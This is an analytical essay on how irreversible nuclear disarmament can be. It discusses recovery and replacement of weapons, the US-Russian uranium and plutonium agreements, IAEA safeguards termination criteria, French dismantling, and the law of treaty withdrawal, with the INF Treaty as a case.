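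The times are expert judgements, and each depends on what else the state has done. Closing the military enrichment plants, for example, adds little if the state still has a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The estimates make most sense for a state that has already taken the earlier steps. Mayhew and colleagues stress that the steps have a greater effect together than separately.

Steps that give more confidence are often less feasible. The last step in the table would give the strongest assurance. It would also be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a known plant is gone more easily than they can confirm that its owners are using it properly. But Mayhew and colleagues expect governments to resist this step because it would deprive most nuclear power stations of fuel.

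Inspections involve a similar trade-off. Under the 1993 agreement on diluting Russian weapon uranium, American monitors could not watch Russian workers dismantle warheads or cut up the uranium cores. They took radiation measurements between the stages and watched the dilution. Washington had pressed for more intrusive access but settled for less. More intrusive access might have made the agreement impossible. Cost matters too. After nearly two decades of experience with the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and Russia negotiated a simpler and cheaper inspection system for New START.

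Some writers doubt that a disarmed state should make its disarmament as irreversible as possible. Jonathan Schell argued that the ability to rebuild weapons would itself preserve deterrence, because a state tempted to rearm would know that others could quickly follow. The US National Academy of Sciences saw some merit in this, since states that could rebuild openly would have less reason to hide a few warheads. But it warned that permitted preparations would make forbidden ones easier to hide, and that states ready to rearm might rush to do so in a crisis. The disagreement is about how governments that have no nuclear weapons but could build them quickly would behave under pressure, and there is no example to learn from.

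### Steps towards zero and the state of zero

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish between making each cut hard to reverse and keeping a disarmed state disarmed. Elbahtimy calls the first aim "irreversibility of the interim". Step 5 of the 2000 document applies to "nuclear disarmament" and "reduction measures", so it covers both aims, but it does not distinguish between them.

Making a partial reduction irreversible requires different measures from making complete disarmament irreversible. A state that goes from 1,000 warheads to 500 needs factories and staff to maintain the 500 it keeps. Cliff and colleagues argue that reversal at this stage is mainly a matter of political will, unless the state has lost all its capacity to make warheads and fissile material. Once the state has no warheads, it no longer needs the factories for maintenance, and closing them becomes the main way to make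 rearmament harder.

What a state does during the cuts still affects how secure zero will be. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its last warhead and changes its mind a year later, perhaps under new leaders. If it left disposing of fissile material and closing plants until the end, it will probably still have the material and the plants, because a year is too short to get rid of them. If it disposed of material as it made the cuts and closed the plants decades earlier, the new leaders will have little left with which to rebuild an arsenal.

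### Recovery and replacement

A state can undo a reduction by returning the old items to use (recovery) or by making new ones (replacement). Measures that prevent recovery may do nothing to prevent replacement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, following detailed procedures and under inspection. Since the treaty collapsed in 2019, the United States and Russia have each made plans to field missiles of this class again, which they can do by building new ones even though the old ones cannot be recovered.

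A state that wants its weapons back quickly will choose the faster route. The time needed to reverse a reduction is therefore the shorter of the recovery time and the replacement time:

reversal time = min(recovery time, replacement time)

The following example uses invented figures. A state with 300 warheads gives up 100 of them and later wants all 100 back. It has these capabilities:

- Its crews can put 50 stored warheads a month back on missiles.
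- Its assembly plant can build 50 warheads a year from existing pits.
- Its pit factory can make 20 pits a year, and the state has enough spare fissile material for 200.
- It could build a plant to extract fissile material from disposed waste in four years, a new pit factory in six, and new plants to produce fissile material in ten. It could build all of these at once.

| What the state has done | Recovery | Replacement | Reversal |
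|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the 100 warheads | 2 months | 5 years | 2 months |
| Dismantled them and stored the pits | 2 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Destroyed the pits and disposed of their material | 9 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Also disposed of its spare material and destroyed the plants that produce it | 9 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| Also destroyed its pit factory | 11 years | 15 years | 11 years |

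In the third row, recovery takes four years to build the extraction plant and five to make 100 pits. Replacement takes only the five years of pit-making, because the state still has spare material. Even if the state had disposed of the old material so thoroughly that extraction took 40 years, reversal would still take five. To lengthen reversal, the state has to deal with its spare material and its production plants. Recovery then becomes the faster route, and the method of disposal matters again.

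The same reasoning applies to the 34 tonnes of plutonium that the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of in 2000. In testimony to Congress quoted by Cliff and colleagues, the nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn said that each country would still have enough weapon-grade plutonium for thousands of warheads. He concluded that disposition could contribute seriously to irreversibility only if it covered far more than 34 tonnes on each side. The National Academy of Sciences similarly argued that once the plutonium is as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in civil spent fuel, further treatment adds little security unless the much larger civil stock gets the same treatment.

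A state that can pursue both routes at once may finish sooner than the rule predicts. The answer also depends on how many warheads the state wants. In the third row, the state would have its first ten new pits after six months. A government may not choose the fastest route if another is cheaper or easier to hide.

### Verification

The risk of detection can deter a reversal, as Switzerland points out, but only if the government expects a penalty. Cliff and colleagues object to treating verification and irreversibility as two aspects of the same thing, because inspectors cannot physically stop a government that goes ahead.

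START I allowed the United States to convert nuclear bombers to conventional roles. Russia complained that the Americans could convert them back, although this would take time and effort. More inspections would not have resolved the complaint, because it concerned what the United States could do later. The two governments never fully agreed on conversion procedures, but they still carried out the treaty.

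The IPNDV, by contrast, includes the likelihood of detection among its criteria for irreversibility, so on its view better inspection makes a reduction more irreversible. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the time a state needs to rearm from the time others have to respond, because inspection can lengthen the second without changing the first. In the third row of the example, the state needs five years to rebuild its 100 warheads. If inspectors notice after six months, other governments have four and a half years to stop the work. If nobody notices for four years, they have one year.

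### What stands in the way of reversal

Each of the four senses of irreversibility refers to a different obstacle to a government rebuilding the weapons it gave up. The obstacle is physical if the state has demolished its pit factory, and institutional if the factory still stands but its skilled machinists have retired. If inexperienced staff could make only ten pits a year instead of 20, replacing 100 warheads would take ten years instead of five. The obstacle is legal if a treaty forbids the state to make pits, and political if voters would punish the government for making them or the government fears sanctions.

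Physical and institutional obstacles slow down a government that has decided to rearm, while legal and political obstacles mainly make that decision less likely. The rule about recovery and replacement does not measure legal and political obstacles, though they may matter more while they last. Cliff and colleagues warn that a change of leadership or a threat to the state's existence could overturn opposition to nuclear weapons, leaving technical and financial barriers as the main ones.

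Other lists divide the subject differently. Wilton Park (2024) used "technical, legal, normative, and political" for a conference it held with the Norwegian and British foreign ministries, the same four headings as Mayhew and Sokov. A study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swiss government commissioned alongside VERTIC's, covers "political, societal, legal and military-technical" aspects. "Technical" usually includes equipment and expertise. Dividing obstacles into physical and institutional separates the two, because a state can destroy a factory in months, whereas expertise may take a generation to fade. "Normative" refers to shared beliefs about what is acceptable, which count as political here because they work by changing what leaders and publics want. SIPRI's "societal" heading overlaps with both the political and the institutional.

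Mayhew and colleagues are sceptical of such lists. They think normative, political and legal measures overlap so much that separating them artificially does little to advance the principle. The measures do overlap, since a treaty can also strengthen a norm and create an inspectorate. But one obstacle to rearmament can disappear while others remain. A new government can abandon its predecessor's policy in a day and leave a treaty in months, but it would still need a factory to build the weapons.

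### Whether the parties need a definition

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published a set of essays on whether governments need a shared understanding of irreversibility. Mayhew and colleagues summarise the arguments. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued that work on the subject needs an agreed vision or definition to progress. Irma Arguello argued that irreversible disarmament is impossible without one. David Santoro also wanted a shared vision but thought it need not be comprehensive or fixed.

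Alice Spilman replied that a single detailed vision is "neither necessary nor possible" and that governments have more flexibility without a definition. Tanya Ogilvie-White thought the principle was already "neither complicated nor ambiguous", but complained that it had become a distant and abstract goal.

Other critics doubt the value of discussing irreversibility at all. Johann Kellerman asked whether the search for a definition diverts effort from disarmament. John Gower and Christine Parthemore argued that the principle limits progress to what the five nuclear-weapon states can agree on. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* mocks the "all but totemic importance" that some disarmament supporters attach to the idea.

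Spilman's case is strongest for individual treaties. The negotiators of the INF Treaty could specify how to destroy each missile, so they did not need a general theory of irreversibility. Mayhew and colleagues come close to her position when they conclude that the parties to each agreement will decide what the word means, and that further debate about a common definition brings diminishing returns. Gibbons and Arguello have the better case on general commitments such as action 2 of the 2010 plan. That text specifies no procedures, so nobody can judge whether a state has complied without knowing what the principle requires. Ogilvie-White may well be right that the general idea is clear, but the bomber dispute shows that two governments can share it and still disagree about how much irreversibility is enough.

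One objection to a graded definition is that any measure could then qualify. If irreversibility is a matter of degree, a government that locks its warheads in storage has achieved a little of it, because returning them to service would take two months instead of no time. This would weaken the distinction between reducing readiness and making irreversible cuts, which matters to many non-nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly told Review Conferences that lowering the readiness of weapons is no substitute for "irreversible cuts".

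The reply is that a scale can have a minimum. The parties could agree, for example, that a cut counts as irreversible only if undoing it would take at least five years. In the invented example, this would exclude both storing the warheads and dismantling them while keeping the pits. Under the strict reading, none of the five rows is irreversible, so these two cases can't be separated from the others. But the reply works only if the parties set a minimum, and they did not set one in 2000 or 2010. A nuclear-weapon state that stores its retired warheads can therefore still claim to be applying the principle.

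## Physical irreversibility: weapons, material and factories

Physical irreversibility depends on how slow or costly it would be to reverse what a state has done to its weapons, material and factories. Dismantling a warhead may contribute little. Mayhew and colleagues observe that the United States and Russia in effect defined dismantlement as removing the fissile material, and a state can build a stored pit (the fissile core of a warhead) into another warhead. Physical irreversibility therefore depends on what the state then does with the uranium and plutonium, and with the plants that could make more.

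### The 1993 uranium purchase

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that Moscow dilute surplus weapon uranium and sell it as reactor fuel. Washington was worried about the security of the Soviet arsenal, and Moscow needed hard currency. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, former officials in Russia's atomic energy and foreign ministries respectively, describe the result in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* as a commercial bargain, unlike the American aid programmes of the same years. In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years.

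Dilution began in 1995 at a plant in the Urals, and three more Russian plants joined later. Workers turned the weapon uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and mixed it with a blendstock, the same gas made with uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. Weapon uranium can leave the mixture with too much uranium-234, an isotope that spoils reactor fuel, so the plants made the blendstock by enriching depleted uranium, the waste of earlier enrichment. The product then met the commercial standard.

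By 2000 Russia was diluting 30 tonnes of weapon uranium a year into 900 tonnes of reactor uranium. If the original material was 90 per cent uranium-235, the mixture averaged 4.4 to 4.5 per cent, which suits an ordinary power reactor. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment in three pipes, two carrying the ingredients in and one taking the product out. They visited the plants at first and later relied on remote equipment. Monitoring also covered the American end, where Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected it to continue into 2015, until the last of the uranium had left for reactor fuel factories.

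The agreement nearly failed for commercial reasons. In 1996 Congress passed a law privatising the American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and restricting sales of the natural uranium that counted as part of each delivery. USEC could no longer pay for that part, and deliveries stopped for more than six months. In 1999 the two governments agreed that USEC would pay only for the enrichment and return an equivalent amount of natural uranium to Russia. The last cargo reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, according to *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent specialists. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue at up to $17 billion. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* reports that the fuel supplied nearly 10 per cent of US electricity over 15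 years.

### How much enrichment survives dilution

No nuclear weapon works with uranium diluted to 4.4 per cent uranium-235, but a state with an enrichment plant could enrich it again. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which ran the American monitoring, claimed that diluted uranium "can no longer be used for nuclear weapons", which is true only while the uranium stays diluted.

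Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of isotopes a plant has to do. A plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and divides it into a richer product and a poorer remainder, called the tails. The calculation gives each stream a value that depends on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in, with each stream weighted by its mass:

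work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

To make one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from reactor uranium at 4.4 per cent, with tails at 0.7 per cent, a plant needs (90 − 0.7) / (4.4 − 0.7) = 24.1 kilograms of feed and leaves 23.1 kilograms of tails. These amounts follow because the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out. The value function used to calculate separative work is 1.758 for the product, 4.885 for the tails and 2.808 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the sum of the product and tails, gives 1.8 + 113.0 − 67.8, or 47 SWU.

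| Feed | Tails | Feed per kilogram at 90 per cent | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor uranium, 4.4 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 24 kg | 47 SWU |
| Reactor uranium, 4.4 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 22 kg | 61 SWU |
| Natural uranium, 0.711 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 218 kg | 193 SWU |

The figures of 47 and 193 are not directly comparable because the first assumes tails of 0.7 per cent and the second 0.3 per cent. A plant that leaves tails at 0.7 per cent does less work because it discards uranium about as rich as natural uranium. With tails at 0.3 per cent in both cases, reaching weapon grade takes 61 units of work from reactor uranium and 193 from natural uranium. Reactor uranium therefore already contains about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade, because most of the effort goes into removing the first large mass of uranium-238.

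The formula's results closely match the contract's figures. At 0.3 per cent tails, making 900 tonnes of reactor uranium from natural uranium would take about 5.4 million SWU and 9,000 tonnes of feed. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov, Russia charged for 5.5 million SWU and about 9,000 tonnes of feed each year.

The state described earlier, which diluted the uranium from 1,000 warheads at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, could re-enrich it in a little under four months if it had kept the diluted uranium and had plants with a capacity of 5.5 million SWU a year. It would also have to rearrange its centrifuges for the higher enrichment, and then make the metal and the warheads. Even so, a large enrichment industry could undo the dilution faster than a small pit factory could make the pits.

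### What export and burning added

Russia sold the diluted uranium abroad, so it could no longer simply re-enrich it for weapons. To recover it, Russia would have had to buy or seize fuel in another country. However, the uranium went to a nuclear-weapon state, so export alone only changed which government might have enriched it again.

Burning the fuel made reversal even harder, because fission destroys most of the uranium-235. Reactors also make some plutonium, but it is inside highly radioactive spent fuel in the United States.

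A state with enrichment plants capable of 5.5 million SWU a year that had burned the uranium from 1,000 warheads could replace it from natural uranium (0.7 per cent U-235) in a little under a year. Starting from reactor uranium (4.4 per cent) would take under four months. Export and burning therefore added about eight months to the time such a state would need to replace the material. For a state with no enrichment plants, dilution alone would have been a serious barrier, because it could not enrich either kind of uranium for use in a weapon.

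Under the 1999 arrangement, each year's natural uranium was enough feed for about 41 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, more than the 30 tonnes that Russia diluted. Western companies took an option to buy much of this natural uranium, but more is available from mines. Enrichment capacity limits replacement of the diluted material, and the agreement left that capacity intact and kept it in use, because four plants were making blendstock.

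### Plutonium and the spent fuel standard

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element, so chemistry cannot separate them, and a state that wants to undo the dilution needs an enrichment plant. Plutonium is harder to dilute this way because it has no plentiful, harmless isotope to mix in. It can be blended with uranium or an inert powder, but these are different elements from plutonium, so chemical processing can separate them again.

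In 1994, the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a practical target, now known as the spent fuel standard, of making surplus weapon plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civil spent fuel (quoted in Mayhew and colleagues). The plutonium in spent fuel is a small fraction of heavy fuel assemblies, which are so radioactive that workers have to handle them remotely from behind thick shielding.

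The Academy's standard is a modest test of irreversibility. It protects well against thieves, who would have to steal the assemblies and build a shielded chemical plant, but less well against a government that already has a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The protection also fades, because much of the long-lasting radiation comes from caesium-137, half of which decays every 30 years. Only about an eighth remains after 90 years. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) states that spent fuel in retrievable storage does not qualify as "practicably irrecoverable", the agency's test for ending inspections. Plutonium can therefore meet the Academy's standard and still count as recoverable under the IAEA's test.

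The standard shaped the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which the United States and Russia signed in August and September 2000. Each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that it had declared surplus. They could either make the plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and irradiate it in reactors, or immobilise it with highly radioactive waste. The parties amended the agreement in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. According to Reporter.gr's *Η Ρωσία εγκαταλείπει τη συμφωνία με τις ΗΠΑ για το πλουτώνιο*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters, disposition was to be by MOX fuel or irradiation in fast-neutron reactors.

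MOX met strong criticism in the United States, and Washington came to prefer "dilute and dispose", in which workers mix the plutonium with inert material and bury it. Russia objected that the Americans had changed method without its approval. The methods leave quite different obstacles:

| Method | Changes the plutonium's isotopes | Adds a strong radiation barrier | What recovery would require |
|---|---|---|---|
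| Irradiation as reactor fuel | Yes | Yes | A reprocessing plant for spent fuel |
| Immobilisation with radioactive waste | No | Yes | Retrieval and shielded chemical processing |
| Dilute and dispose | No | No | Excavation and chemical separation |

The case for irradiation is that it leaves the plutonium no longer weapon-grade. A state that later recovered it would have to design a warhead for a less convenient mixture of isotopes or find other plutonium. This obstacle is real but limited, since a state can make a weapon with plutonium from power-reactor fuel. Dilute and dispose relies more on the burial site to prevent recovery. Its supporters can answer that other governments would notice a large excavation and that a nuclear-weapon state would find it easier to use plutonium it already had in storage. The second point is a strong argument about which route the state would choose, but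 it depends on the state keeping other plutonium. If both countries had planned to give up their whole stocks, the difference between the methods would have mattered much more.

### The end of the plutonium agreement

President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the plutonium disposition agreement in October 2016. According to IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016), he blamed "unfriendly actions" by the United States, a threat to strategic stability, and American "inability" to carry out its side of the disposition. The dispute over method had thus combined with a much broader political dispute. Putin's decree also stated that the plutonium covered by the agreement would not be used for nuclear weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose.

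Russia formally ended the agreement in 2025. IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) dates the vote in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, to 8 October and the upper house's approval to 22 October. Putin signed the law on 27 October. According to TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US*, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the Duma that nobody could currently meet Russia's conditions for renewing the agreement. He cited American sanctions and NATO's eastward expansion among the reasons for the original suspension. An AFP report in The Moscow Times, *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With U.S* (2025), describes the agreement as "already defunct".

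The 2016 pledge may have outlived the agreement. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) calls the pledge's legal status unclear but says it appears to remain in force unless a later presidential decree revokes it. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) states more definitely that the ban on military use still applies. Even if it does, a decree does not make plutonium physically harder to use. A president could reverse the ban with another decree, which would not be possible for the uranium already burned in American reactors.

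In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia had also worked with the IAEA on methods to verify that surplus material from weapons stayed out of their weapons programmes. The methods were meant to work without first transforming the material, even when its shape or composition was secret. Mayhew and colleagues report that the three developed a technical approach for plutonium that both countries' defence establishments found acceptable, though the parties never fully implemented the initiative. Such inspection could have revealed a reversal early, but it would not have made the plutonium harder to put back into a weapon.

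### "Practicably irrecoverable"

Long before these agreements, the IAEA had to decide when nuclear material is so hard to recover that inspectors can stop counting it. Its model safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states, INFCIRC/153, allows safeguards to end when the material has been consumed, when it is too dilute to use for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or when it has become "practicably irrecoverable" (many writers say "practically irrecoverable"). Low-enriched uranium is not dilute enough to qualify, so the agency continues to inspect it.

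The agreement does not define the phrase, and Mayhew and colleagues think the omission was probably intentional. In the safeguards debates of the mid-1960s, IAEA member states had argued that the test should be economic as well as technical, because some recovery operations might be feasible but too expensive. That made it difficult to set a fixed limit, because two drums may hold the same amount of plutonium, one in ash and the other in a hard ceramic, and the ceramic may take far more work to process.

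The IAEA convened specialists in 1988 and 1989 to settle technical criteria for ending safeguards on nuclear waste. *Unresolved-issues concerning the final disposal of nuclear material discards* records that the 1989 meetings reached no consensus on several significant issues, including how recoverable material is from highly radioactive waste and whether mixing waste with inert material should count. The mixing question resembles the later dispute over dilute and dispose. In 1991, Fattah and Khlebnikov, who both worked for the agency at the time, proposed criteria in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*. They conceded that universal criteria would be unrealistic because waste varies so much in form, quantity, concentration and composition.

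These efforts produced workable rules for particular kinds of waste, but no universal definition. The IAEA adopted an internal policy in mid-1994, as *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards* explains. The agency has to approve how the waste is handled and find that its type, treatment and concentration of nuclear material meet specific criteria. It also asks the state to report any later movement or processing.

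A further meeting of specialists in 2016 reviewed the rules. It recommended that recovery from waste should be less attractive than other ways of getting the same material, and for enriched uranium and plutonium it proposed ten times the effort of production from ore. Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, turned the comparison with ore into a formula, though without yet including the factor of ten:

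T = c × W × Σ(k × E × H × V)

T is the highest concentration at which safeguards could end, in grams per tonne of waste. W is the mass of material that counts as significant for a weapon. Plutonium has a W of 8 kilograms and natural uranium has a W of 10,000 kilograms, so the limit for plutonium is much lower. The sum covers five recovery steps, from opening the container to producing a pure oxide. For each step, k is its share of the total effort, E is its difficulty compared with ore, H allows for radiation and V allows for changes in volume. The constant c sets the limit for natural uranium in ore at 1,000 grams per tonne.

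For waste in cement, for example, Hogue and colleagues judge that opening the container takes twice the effort needed for ore, while the other four steps take the same effort. Opening accounts for only 5 per cent of the total effort for ore, so recovery is 5 per cent harder overall and the limit for natural uranium rises from 1,000 to 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the limit is only about 3 grams per tonne. For plutonium in highly radioactive ceramic, the limit is 22 grams per tonne, so a state would have to process about 360 tonnes to obtain 8 kilograms.

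Hogue and colleagues call their estimates of effort "somewhat subjective" and expect specialists to revise them. Euratom bases its limits on the concentration of uranium in ore and ignores the form of the waste, so Euratom and the IAEA could reach different conclusions about the same drum of waste.

A definition of irreversible disposition would face the same difficulty. No single number would work for all material, because the right limit depends on the material's form and on what else the state could use. Limits for particular materials are feasible, and each should be set by comparing the difficulty of recovery with that of the easiest alternative. The IAEA rule works despite its vague wording partly because the agreement lets the IAEA decide when safeguards end ("upon determination by the Agency"). The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted an equally vague principle but did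 not assign anyone to decide whether it has been met.

### France's factories and test site

France applied the word "irreversible" to two production sites that the 2000 and 2010 passages on irreversibility do not mention. It stopped making plutonium for weapons at Marcoule in 1992 and highly enriched uranium at Pierrelatte in 1996, when it also began to dismantle the production units at both sites. The French report to the 2015 Review Conference, which Norway and the United Kingdom quote, described the intended result as "complete and irreversible". It put the total cost at €6 billion, of which France had already spent €2 billion.

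The cost of dismantling a nuclear site is evidence of commitment, but it does not measure how hard the decision would be to reverse. Much of the expense at an old site comes from making contaminated buildings and waste safe. A government could cut up the essential equipment early and cheaply, then spend decades cleaning the site without making a restart any less likely. It could also spend large sums on a plant while leaving the most useful machines intact. A better test would be how much money and time it would take to produce the same material again.

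By that test, the dismantling prevents France from recovering its old military plants but not from replacing them. France still has large civil plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium, which would shorten any delay in producing new weapons material. It also kept its existing arsenal and the material in it, so the dismantling mainly prevents the arsenal from growing rapidly. The dismantling would matter more if France gave up its warheads and fissile material, because it would then need new material to build any weapon.

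France also dismantled its Pacific test site, on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa, after its last nuclear tests in 1996. It demolished the test installations by 1998, and international experts then visited the site with IAEA involvement. This removed the quickest way to resume testing, though a government could prepare another site. Losing the site hinders France more in developing new types of warhead than in rebuilding a type it has already tested.

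The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear-weapon states have not joined, goes further than France did by requiring the "elimination or irreversible conversion" of all facilities related to nuclear weapons. Conversion is cheaper than demolition and preserves useful industry, but a converted enrichment plant still contains centrifuges. How irreversible the conversion is depends on whether the plant's owners could rearrange the centrifuges for weapons production without inspectors noticing.

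### Destroying objects while new ones can be made

Critics of physical measures can argue that the uranium agreement still left Russia with enough material for thousands of warheads. In 1999 nationalist members of the Duma argued that the agreement weakened Russian defence and wanted parliament to discuss withdrawing. Rybachenkov, representing the foreign ministry at the hearing, replied that it would barely affect the country's defences. He cited Western estimates that Russia would have 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium left. At 25 kilograms a warhead, that would be enough for about 28,000 warheads. The Duma rejected withdrawal.

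Pavlov and Rybachenkov nevertheless call the agreement "an effective instrument of irreversible nuclear disarmament". That description is fair for the 500 tonnes but overstates how far the agreement limited Russia's ability to arm itself. The agreement was politically acceptable in Moscow partly because it left Russia with so much material. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish "irreversible removal" of existing weapons or materials from "irreversible restrictions" on the capacity to make new ones, and the agreement achieved only the removal.

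Removing the material can still delay rearmament. Replacing all 500 tonnes from natural uranium would take about 109,000 tonnes of feed and 96 million SWU. Plants with a capacity of 5.5 million SWU a year would need more than 17 years to do this, so a state with no other stock could not return quickly to an arsenal of 20,000 warheads. But once workers had rearranged the centrifuges, the same plants could enrich enough uranium for ten warheads, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, in about four days. Disposing of old material therefore does much more to prevent a large rebuilding programme than a small one, unless the state also gives up most of its enrichment capacity.

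New production also gives other governments more to detect. Crews can return stored warheads to missiles inside military bases, using vehicles and equipment already there. A state that has to replace its nuclear material must bring uranium into a plant, alter the plant, move the product to a workshop and make new parts. Inspectors or intelligence agencies could notice any of these steps.

The chance of detecting new production depends on inspectors' access. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, IAEA inspectors already account for the uranium in civil enrichment plants, and a change in enrichment would be a serious warning. The nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only where they choose to. If such a state disposed of its surplus uranium but kept an uninspected enrichment plant, its rivals might learn of new production only from satellites or spies. Satellite images might not reveal much, because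 an existing plant can change what it produces without looking very different from above.

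## Legal irreversibility: commitments that a state cannot easily leave

A state that dilutes or burns its uranium can still make more, but a treaty can forbid it from doing so. How much the ban adds depends on how easily the state can leave the treaty.

Diplomats often ask for "legally binding" disarmament as though binding meant permanent. These are separate properties, and two more matter as well:

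- A commitment is binding if breaking it would violate international law.
- It is permanent if it has no end date.
- It is closed to withdrawal if a party has no right to leave.
- It is enforceable if somebody can compel a party to comply or make it pay for not complying.

Few arms control commitments have all four. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, but any of them may leave on three months' notice. New START was binding but temporary. A government's announcement that it will stop nuclear testing may have no end date, but it is usually only a political commitment. However, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements about ending atmospheric tests were legally binding. The principle of irreversibility may not be binding, because parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty dispute the status of the documents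 that contain it.

### The rules on leaving a treaty

The general rules on leaving treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. France and the United States are not parties to it, but governments and courts treat most of its rules as customary law that binds every state. Article 54 allows a party to leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987).

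A party normally has no right to leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, according to *Article 56*, a legal commentary on the rule for such treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give 12 months' notice. A two-party treaty ends when either party lawfully leaves.

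A treaty is usually harder to leave if it has no withdrawal clause, yet arms control negotiators nearly always include one. Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, whom Mayhew and colleagues quote, call this the "irreversibility paradox". A withdrawal clause makes the steps taken under an agreement reversible, but fewer states would join without one.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a typical withdrawal clause. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must explain these events to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council three months in advance. The withdrawing state decides whether its reasons are good enough, and the treaty gives nobody the power to reject them.

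Only North Korea has tried to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under article X. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal in June with one day of the three-month notice period left, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

The Vienna Convention also allows a party to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia on this ground, even though both countries' communist governments had fallen since they signed it. A government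 facing a new enemy would find it much easier to use a supreme-interests clause.

When a treaty ends, the parties no longer have to perform it, but that does not undo what they have already done under it. Neither side can demand the return of missiles it destroyed, but the treaty no longer bars either from building replacements.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, had no end date. Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States also suspended its obligations that month, relying on the rule that a party may suspend a treaty that the other has seriously breached, and Russia suspended its own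 in response. The treaty ended on 2 August.

The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and those missiles remain destroyed. But on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. It was a version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy had kept because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty banned making and flight-testing ground-launched missiles but did not ban research on them, so engineers could lawfully prepare while it was still in force.

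Mayhew and colleagues note that each side could also keep the nuclear explosive devices from its missiles, although it had to crush the warhead bodies around them. The treaty made the missiles impossible to recover, but both countries kept the industry and nuclear devices they would need for replacements. Little else prevented them from building new missiles once the ban lapsed.

The ban had also become hard to enforce. Inspections continued for ten years after the three years of destruction, and then the parties let them end to save money. From 2001 the ban was still permanent, but the two governments had no agreed way to check suspected violations. They still had the Special Verification Commission, a joint body for disputes, but according to Mayhew and colleagues they failed to use it properly when the United States accused Russia of cheating. The main legal remedy left to the United States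 was to end the ban, which also freed Russia from it.

The treaty restrained both sides for a long time. By the late 1990s or early 2000s Russia was considering long-range conventional missiles, but the treaty barred it from launching either conventional or nuclear versions from land. Russia nevertheless remained a party until 2019. If the American accusation is correct, Moscow preferred cheating to leaving openly, which suggests that it expected withdrawal to have harmful consequences.

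A notice period matters most when a state's physical disarmament measures are easiest to reverse. In the invented example from earlier, a state needs two months to return 100 stored warheads to missiles, but five years to replace them if it has destroyed their pits. Suppose a treaty forbids both actions, requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and bans all preparation until the notice expires. A state that obeys the treaty would then need eight months to return stored warheads, four times as long as before, and five and a half years to replace destroyed ones, only a tenth longer. The notice period matters much less if the state may prepare during it, as the United States could under the INF Treaty.

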